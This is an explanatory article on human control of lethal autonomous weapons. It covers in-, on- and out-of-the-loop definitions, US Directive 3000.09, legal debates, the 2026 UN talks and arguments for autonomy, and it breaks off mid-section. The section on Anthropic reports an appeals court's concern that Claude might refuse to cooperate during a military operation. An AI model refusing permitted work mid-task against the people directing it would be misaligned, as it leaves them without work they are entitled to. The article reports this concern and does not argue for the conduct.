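# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of lethal autonomous weapons, and the case for slowing them in a crisis

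## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some missile defenses and drones can already do this, and the debate about them is largely about how much a person must do before or during each attack. Soldiers, diplomats and campaigners usually describe the person as in, on or out of the loop, which is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. Some of them hold that a person should approve every attack. Others accept supervision, or even full autonomy, where events move too fast for approval. A smaller number of authors propose that militaries make autonomous weapons act more slowly when a crisis is unstable, but no state has adopted this idea as doctrine.

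Imagine an armed drone circling over a bridge. Its camera picks up a truck, and its software classifies it as a mobile missile launcher. An operator several kilometers away can see the drone's video on a screen.

A human is in the loop when the weapon attacks only if a person approves. For example, a drone might send its operator a picture of a truck with a request to fire, then circle while it waits for an answer. A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. In this case, the drone sends the same picture with a thirty-second countdown and an abort button, and fires at zero unless the operator aborts. A human is out of the loop when no person can approve or stop an individual attack once the weapon is active. The drone then fires as soon as its software classifies the truck as a target.

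An alert operator with half a minute to look will get the same result in the loop as on it. If the truck is a launcher, the drone destroys it. If it is a fuel tanker, the operator withholds approval or presses abort. The results differ only when the operator does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed, the operator is watching another screen, or thirty seconds were not enough to be sure. The drone then holds its fire if the human is in the loop, but fires if the human is on the loop. A military choosing between the two arrangements is therefore choosing which mistake to risk when an operator is absent or overloaded, missing a launcher or destroying a fuel tanker. If the countdown lasts only half a second, the operator has no chance to press abort, and being on the loop differs little from being out of it.

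### Which step of the kill chain?

An attack involves several choices, and a person may make some of them and have no part in others. Militaries call the steps from detecting a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result the kill chain. At the bridge, a commander first chose the place and hours of the patrol. Somebody also chose what the software looks for, perhaps only launchers. Then the camera finds a truck and the software labels it, and a person may or may not check the label. Next comes selection, the choice to attack this truck. When to fire can be a separate choice, because an operator may mark the truck and leave the drone to shoot once it has a clear line of fire. Software then steers the munition to the truck. Afterwards, a person or a program examines the result and judges whether to attack again.

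A human can be in the loop at any one of those steps and not at the others. Suppose an operator marks the truck and leaves the timing to the drone. The operator is in the loop for the selection, because the drone will not attack a truck that nobody has marked. For the firing, the operator is on the loop if the drone accepts a late abort and out of the loop if it does not. Without a late abort, the operator could not stop the strike if the truck pulled up beside a bus after being marked.

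*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) makes a similar point by separating four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but its targeting is not autonomous. The paper describes the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, as nearly the reverse, because it targets with motion detectors and its other three functions are not autonomous. A single autonomy score for each weapon would hide this difference.

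### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so writers on the subject often use those in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. These definitions classify weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the software is.

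An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

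The Pentagon treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a ship's gun that fires by itself is autonomous even if a sailor stands ready to stop it. Its definition of supervision also requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before the damage is done.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator decides which targets or specific target groups to engage. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Crews using these must follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and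 not a general class of target or a model of tank.

Applied to a weapon like the drone at the bridge, the definitions give this result:

| What a person chooses | What software settles | If the person is silent when the shot is due | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An area and a period | What counts as a target, which one, when | Attack goes ahead | Autonomous |
| An area and a type of target | Which individual target, when | Attack goes ahead | Autonomous |
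| One discrete group | Order and timing within the group | Attack goes ahead | Semi-autonomous |
| One individual target | Timing and final guidance | Attack goes ahead | Semi-autonomous |
| One individual target and the moment of firing | Final guidance at most | No attack | Semi-autonomous |

Adding a working stop button to the autonomous weapons in the table would make them operator-supervised. Three of the five rows describe semi-autonomous weapons, but only the weapon in the last row requires someone to act at the moment of firing. The department separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons at the selection of the target, which may come minutes before the shot.

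The three categories already appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judges that the 2023 revision clarified the policy without changing much of its substance. Some of the new wording is still relevant to human control. The revision replaced "human operator" with "operator," a change that *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* singles out, and "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised," but the glossary defines an operator as a person in both versions. Target selection, which in 2012 was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, is now the "identification" of a target for engagement, a word closer to what a sensor does than to what a commander does. The revision also adds a definition of a specific target group and a remark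 under "failure" that minimizing failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets."

The 2012 policy required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operators, they would not select and engage targets nobody had chosen beforehand. The 2023 policy has no matching sentence, so readers have to infer what should happen when contact is lost. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still provides some guidance, because a drone built to pick its own targets once its link fails would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need a separate review by senior officials.

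The department excludes cyber weapons and mines from these definitions, though mines arguably fit the words "select and engage" as well as many drones do. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively. The definitions may change soon. President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December.

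### Matching the two vocabularies

In the Congressional Research Service's terms, semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, makes the first two pairings too, but calls them rough. One important mismatch is that a person may approve an attack well before the weapon strikes. If "in the loop" means that a person approves the attack, a missile that finds its selected target ten minutes after launch has a human in the loop only in the sense that somebody approved the attack earlier. The article's example is Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then correct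 their course after losing the radio signal, rank targets by computer vision and detonate without a further command.

*Warfare (2026)*, an encyclopedia entry, uses the terms differently. It equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that may decide when to fire, but only after a person has selected the target. The Congressional Research Service would put that rifle in the loop. The entry reserves "in the loop" for weapons that do nothing without a human action, such as a pistol. It calls the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" generally one of degree. It puts a sentry gun out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets on its own once activated.

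That test matches the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The problem is the entry's middle category, whose examples include both the rifle and a car on cruise control. If the person does nothing, the car keeps going but the rifle doesn't fire. The category therefore doesn't show what happens when the person fails to act, which is the most useful distinction the loop terms can make. A reader who sees "on the loop" in a company brochure or a minister's speech would do well to ask first what the weapon does if no one acts.

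### Two standards that do not require approval of each attack

Governments also argue over two standards of control. Many states and campaigners call for *meaningful human control*, which means that people must understand, and be able to limit, what a weapon attacks, where and when. US policy instead calls for *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force. Neither standard requires a person to approve every shot, though people often assume that both do, and some supporters of meaningful human control want a treaty to require such approval as well.

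People can exercise control over a weapon well before it fires. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2022) lists three forms of control that have emerged from the UN talks: limits on the weapon itself, limits on the environment in which a military uses it, and interaction between person and machine during use. A commander who restricts a weapon to attacking radar emitters over open sea for one hour has limited it a great deal without approving any single attack. Participants in the talks differ on how much more is necessary. Brazil has tied meaningful human control to a capacity to intervene and override "when operationally possible," which a human on the loop could satisfy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, wants enough time for a person to deliberate on the nature of the target, which is much closer to requiring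 approval of each attack.

The American standard is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper saying that no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. However, the Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Operators must also have an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

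A US delegation told the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any, even with control over every aspect of the weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh, who quote this statement, distinguish direct control, such as a power to override, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the system's performance after design and testing. The American standard relies heavily on indirect control. Its weakness is that "appropriate" has no agreed threshold, so an outsider can hardly show that a given weapon falls below it. Just Security finds "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as "appropriate".

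Even senior officers have misread American policy as requiring human approval. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Two months later a four-star general said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen wrote that both were wrong and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The misreading continued after the policy was revised in 2023. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive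 doesn't say this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes the opposite. The phrase does appear in other Pentagon documents. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 contrasts "human in the loop" systems with ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor.

### The same hardware in different categories

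The definitions depend on what the operator does, so a change of orders can move a weapon from one category to another even if the machine is unchanged.

The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars. According to CSIS, in its autonomous mode it circles over a region for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars. It then homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the region, the launch time and the contents of the library, but not the individual radar. Because the library is a list of target types, the Harpy in this mode is autonomous under the directive, and its manufacturer also calls it autonomous. If a crew already knew of a particular radar and launched a Harpy so that its seeker switched on with only that radar in range, they would have a good case under the rule for fire-and-forget munitions that they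 were using it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

Authors classify Phalanx, the US Navy's rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship, differently, and its category also depends on the crew's orders. *Warfare* classes it as out of the loop, along with the Israeli missile defense system Iron Dome, and says that a person may have some control but monitors and reacts far less well than the machine. Under the directive, a Phalanx that fires by itself while a sailor can stop it in time is an operator-supervised weapon, which makes it on the loop. If the captain ordered that the gun engage only targets a sailor had selected, it would be operating semi-autonomously. Despite the different labels, both the encyclopedia entry and the directive treat a gun that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous. The directive then separates out the guns that an operator can stop in time.

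The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defense company, have moved toward more human involvement. Just Security reports that Anduril marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop," meaning that the drone could carry out a whole mission while a person watched and could intervene. In a 2023 interview, though, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. If forces use it that way, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is working as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence is thin, since it comes from the company's marketing and an interview with its head, and a software setting or an order might lift the restriction. The Pentagon's review rules account for this by not exempting a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes from senior review merely because its users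 keep to the semi-autonomous one.

Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon was in, because the wreckage it leaves looks the same either way. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

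### A formation that scatters

A case in Just Security is hard to classify under the American definitions. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. At launch the swarm seems semi-autonomous, because a person has selected a discrete group of the kind the directive gives as an example. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have broken formation to look for cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for them one by one.

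The brigade could argue that nothing important has changed, because these are the same tanks a person selected, and software is allowed to time the shots and decide the order of the targets. This argument is persuasive if a surveillance drone has kept each tank in view since the selection and passes the positions to the swarm, because the swarm is then attacking the same vehicles the operator chose.

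It is much less persuasive if the swarm carries only a program that recognizes tanks and a boundary on a map. At an assumed 30 kilometers an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometers in the twenty minutes between sighting and launch, so by launch the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers, and they can move farther during the drones' flight. The program would also match any other tank within the boundary, including one from another unit or one whose crew was trying to surrender. The operator has in effect chosen an area and a type of target, and the directive expressly says that a type of tank is not a specific target group. A tighter boundary makes a wrong attack less likely, but the drones still choose among whatever tanks they find. Just Security itself says that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander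 who approved the original strike would answer for an unlawful attack.

The Department of Defense could fix some of this by stating how long, and through what changes, a selected group remains the same group. Meanwhile, the general rule on engagements helps in part, because it requires a swarm to stop or get new input from an operator if it cannot do what its commander intended. An operator with a working link can look at the scattered tanks and select them again. If the enemy has jammed the link, no input can arrive, so a swarm that follows the rule breaks off the attack, while one built to continue unless called back would keep attacking.

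## The case for human approval of each attack

An operator who checks the scattered tanks again before the drones strike may see that one crew has climbed out with its hands up, or that civilian cars are now on the road. People who want a human to approve every attack believe that the laws of war require this check, and that killing without it would be wrong even if the laws did not require it.

### Judgment at the moment of attack

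International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three rules that apply to every attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

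Software that recognizes tanks handles only a small part of this. It may tell a tank from a tractor but miss that the crew has surrendered. Proportionality is harder, because it requires comparing civilian lives with the military value of a target, which changes. A bridge matters much more before an enemy column crosses it than after, so a risk to civilians that is acceptable in the morning may be excessive by noon. Supporters of human approval conclude that a person must make this comparison for each attack.

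Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, thinks that weapons built on current technology may mistake a wounded or surrendering soldier for one who is still fighting, because they cannot understand contextual signals as a person does. WGCU reported her view in November 2026 in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar argument about civilians, drawing on his time as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan. A child crouched by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or about to shoot. Soldiers judge such scenes by context and behavior, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will give software that judgment. He limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous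 weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor.

These arguments depend on what software can do, so progress in AI could weaken them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early in the debate that machines free of fear and anger might obey the law better than soldiers do. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that Arkin himself saw "daunting problems" still to solve, and that existing and foreseeable weapons would fall short of a trained and conscientious soldier in many situations. Because their forecast dates from 2021, it is weak evidence about the weapons of late 2026.

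However, Amoroso and Tamburrini give people two roles besides acting as a fail-safe when a weapon goes wrong. A person can answer for the attack, and can be the moral agent who decides to take a life. Neither role depends on how accurate the machine is. If only someone who understands what killing means may decide to kill, even a perfect target classifier may not make that decision. Someone who judges weapons only by how many people they wrongly kill will reject that premise, and better software will not resolve the disagreement.

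### Who answers for a mistake?

In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains. Radio intercepts indicated enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible.

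His account shows accountability working, because investigators could ask one identifiable person what he knew and why he gave the order. It does not show that human approval prevents mistakes, since a human approved this one. Ramos had air support, radios, elite soldiers and several sources that agreed. He writes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. One firefight also cannot show how often people err compared with machines.

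An autonomous weapon makes blame harder to assign because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines. In The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert talks on these weapons, describes this as the gap that some governments want new rules to close. Suppose a drone launched to hunt for missile trucks destroys a bus. The commander may not have intended or foreseen that strike, and the programmers may not have known where the drone would be used.

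A commander is still responsible for choosing to launch the weapon, so the accountability gap is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. Requiring approval would not always assign blame fairly. It would identify an operator, but it is hard to blame someone who had four seconds and a label on a screen. Approval improves accountability only if the operator had enough time and information to decide, and whether operators have that when weapons operate at machine speed is an empirical question.

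### Doubting an alarm, refusing an order

In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported that the United States had launched a nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, knew the system was new and untested, judged the alert false, and did not pass it up the chain of command as an attack. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) uses the episode to argue that a human should stay in the loop for any decision involving lethal force.

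Petrov doubted the alarm because he knew the satellite system, Oko, was unproven. That knowledge was not in the satellite data, so a program built to act on Oko's signal would have acted. His position resembled that of a human in the loop, since the alarm went no further unless he passed it on.

But Petrov was assessing a warning, not approving an attack, and people above him would have decided whether to retaliate. The case is famous because he was right, and it cannot show how many officers in his position would have believed the alarm or dismissed a real one. Getto presents it as a near-disaster caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although Petrov is better described as resisting that bias. Getto is more persuasive in arguing that it helped Petrov to have time to doubt, which an officer facing dozens of simultaneous high-confidence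 alerts might not have.

A person can also refuse an order. According to WGCU, human rights groups warn that someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. A government that gave soldiers the same order would need many of them to obey, and some might not. Requiring human approval of each attack preserves this check only while the approvers are numerous and free to refuse. A regime could instead appoint a few loyal operators, which is a reason to ban such weapons outright rather than rely on human approval.

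### Three demands that people run together

Public debate often mixes up approval of every attack, meaningful human control, and a ban on certain weapons, which would have different effects. Much of meaningful human control can happen before launch, without anyone approving each attack. A ban would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, but it could still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself.

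The main forum for these demands is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In their positions for the 2026 talks, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots did not ask for a rule that a person approve every attack.

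The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, allAfrica reports: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to apply force against people. It wants restrictions on the rest. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC raises the concern that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. At the expert group's September session, it asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a house that soldiers are using as a command post would not, because it may no longer be in military use when the weapon arrives.

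Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, supports human control that includes oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's operation, a rule that only a human can change its targets or mission, and the ability to deactivate it. The organization also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to later negotiations. To address unpredictability, it asked for requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

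Stop Killer Robots also calls for human control, and considers an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in context a key part of that control. It has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2026, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in urging states to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

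The demand for approval itself comes more from individual authors. Getto wants it for any lethal or escalatory decision, and Ramos for close combat on the ground. A proposal that Norway supported in September could connect approval with control exercised beforehand by limiting how many engagements a weapon may carry out before a person authorizes it again. Depending on the limit, a person might have to approve every engagement, or one approval might cover twenty.

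### Does existing law require approval?

Several governments reply that existing law already regulates attacks and does not require a person to approve each one. Israel's delegate objected to wording that might require a human determination in each use, according to the automatic transcript of the September session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel holds that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. Singapore also pointed out that the law requires attackers to assess expected effects, not to predict them perfectly.

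This reply is largely right as a statement of the law. The ICRC, which has good reason to read the rules strictly, told the same meeting that they require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, which a commander can sometimes do before launch.

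A judgment made before launch may not always be enough. Norway's delegate argued that the duty of constant care, in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care from capacity. A commander who studies an area diligently, then launches a drone for nine hours with no means of recalling it, has taken care but has no capacity to act if a school bus drives into the area. Norway also answered Singapore's objection. In Norway's reading, nobody has to control the weapon constantly, but whenever the law requires a new judgment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon.

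On this reading, existing law makes approval necessary only where people have no other way to make the required judgment in time. A captain far from shipping lanes and air routes can decide in advance that anything flying at the ship at missile speed is a missile. But nobody can know in advance who will be standing in a particular street, so a look just before firing may be the only practical way to comply with the law. The legal case for approval is therefore strong in towns and weak on the open sea, and Ramos draws a similar line from experience.

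Amoroso and Tamburrini would turn this variation into a rule. Higher levels of human control would apply by default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Their approach guards against commanders who are too confident about what a weapon will do, but it depends on states agreeing, which has been difficult. It also leaves room for the moral argument that the law should not permit attacks without human approval, even if the law now permits them.

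### The treaty talks in 2026

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft at the start of 2026, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." By September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead. Israel supported the change because it thought the older phrase suggested ongoing human control over a weapon's operation. Pakistan opposed it because "human" now applied only to judgment, so a reader might think a machine could control itself. Norway called the new word order a major concession but was willing to consider it if the rest of the text still made clear what human control meant.

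The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of September 4. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report keeps a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. It also keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrows its scope from international law to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes.

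Even the surviving wording is far from requiring human approval for each attack. According to the transcript of that day's United Nations meeting, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The chair also recorded an interpretation of the exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". This interpretation closely matches the American rule, so it leaves the same uncertainty about a formation that scatters after launch.

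In October a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, L.37, calling on the convention's members to negotiate rules. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to allAfrica, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The vote shows wide support among governments for negotiations, but it isn't binding, and the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty there.

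Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose the form. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that the laws of war exist to prevent. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and before the November conference it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Israel objects on similar grounds to Russia but puts more emphasis on control before use. Türkiye, which was not among the five, also opposes a binding treaty and wants to protect its defense research and companies' proprietary technology.

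The November conference ended in a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but the states that object most could then stay out.

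### A statutory floor in the United States

Congress could act without waiting for the talks in Geneva. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive weapons that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group wants human approval to be the default, so that the military has to justify removing the person. Before winning a contract, suppliers would also have to document a system's training data, known failures and the settings in which forces should not use it.

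The group chose five seconds because, in its reading of the research, people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. One of the studies it relied on tested people's awareness of traffic in automated driving, a much easier task than deciding whether to kill someone. The group presents five seconds as a minimum, and as not enough without training and good displays.

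The proposed minimum delay is too short by the group's own standard, because the group argues that an operator cannot process and override a machine's recommendation in ten seconds or less. Its main examples of failed supervision are accidents with Patriot air-defense missiles, a type of weapon that the exemption would probably cover. A minimum delay also doesn't determine whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. A five-second countdown with an abort button would satisfy a loosely written law and put the human on the loop. The group calls its proposal "Human in the Loop Delay Minima," which suggests that it wants the weapon to wait for approval, but Congress would have to write that requirement into the statute.

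### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to set a limit by contract. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or directly see how the military used the model. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Neither the law of war nor Pentagon policy requires human approval of each attack, so this would include some weapons with no human in the loop. Anthropic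 agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Anthropic objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This position is narrower than a demand for human approval of every attack, and better models could in principle remove the objection. Anthropic also said it had never objected to particular military operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the military used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, within Maven, a system that identifies potential targets for people to act on.

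On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic and called its concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defense work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and by March 3 Hegseth had designated the company a risk under two laws.

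Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated the first of the two laws. It also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and that this law does not require malicious intent.

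Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither court decided whether a person must approve an attack. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, with support from 17 former national security officials. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

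## The case for supervised and full autonomy

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in autonomous weapons, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not oppose such weapons in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense." People who favor autonomy see the same military need but are more optimistic about the machines. They argue that some attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve a response, that jamming can cut the link to the operator, that drones may outnumber the people available to control them, and that software may identify some targets more accurately than a tired soldier.

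Some supporters would keep a person on the loop who can stop the weapon, while others would give up even that control, at least in some circumstances. The four reasons do not all support the same position.

### Speed, jamming, numbers and accuracy

Speed is the least disputed argument for autonomy. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 24 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters a second. The crew has eighty seconds, which is enough for an officer to approve one interception. If twenty missiles arrive together, the officer has four seconds for each, and less if the crew wants a second shot at any it misses the first time. Supporters therefore want the captain to be able to switch the ship's defenses to automatic. Dozens of militaries already use such missile defenses, CSIS notes, and many people who want to ban other autonomous weapons would allow these. But with four seconds per missile,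 the sailor supervising the system can't judge each shot, and can realistically only switch the whole system off if it goes wrong.

The argument is weaker when a military starts the attack itself. A drone's operator can be under time pressure too, because a missile truck may drive away a few minutes after firing, but a few minutes is long enough to look at a picture.

Jamming is a problem mainly for weapons that operate far from their crews. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI steers many drones over their last 500 meters. If a person has already picked the target, this is only autonomous guidance. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine go further, increasingly choosing their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

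A drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target can either turn back or find and attack a target on its own. If it always turns back, an enemy can defeat a whole fleet of drones with a jammer. Putting a human on the loop does not solve this problem. An operator who can't send an approval can't send an abort either, so a supervised drone that continues its mission under jamming is operating with full autonomy. Jamming is therefore an argument for full autonomy, and the argument is strongest where a mistake is unlikely, such as in an attack on a warship's radar far out at sea.

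The shortage of operators has a similar implication. Anduril advertises drones that work in teams under a single person, according to Just Security. If one operator commands fifty drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, the operator receives a request for approval every six seconds. An operator who spends thirty seconds on each request can answer only one in five, while the other drones wait. With the human on the loop, all fifty can keep attacking, but the operator still has time to examine only one attack in five, so the military gains firepower by letting the other four go ahead unchecked. The military could instead give each operator fewer drones, whereas it can't slow down an incoming missile.

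David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has come to accept the claim about accuracy. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or respect proportionality. According to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian account of his June 2026 interview with The Guardian, he now thinks AI can weigh what a drone operator weighs, including whether the target is legitimate, whether the identification is correct and whether civilians would die.

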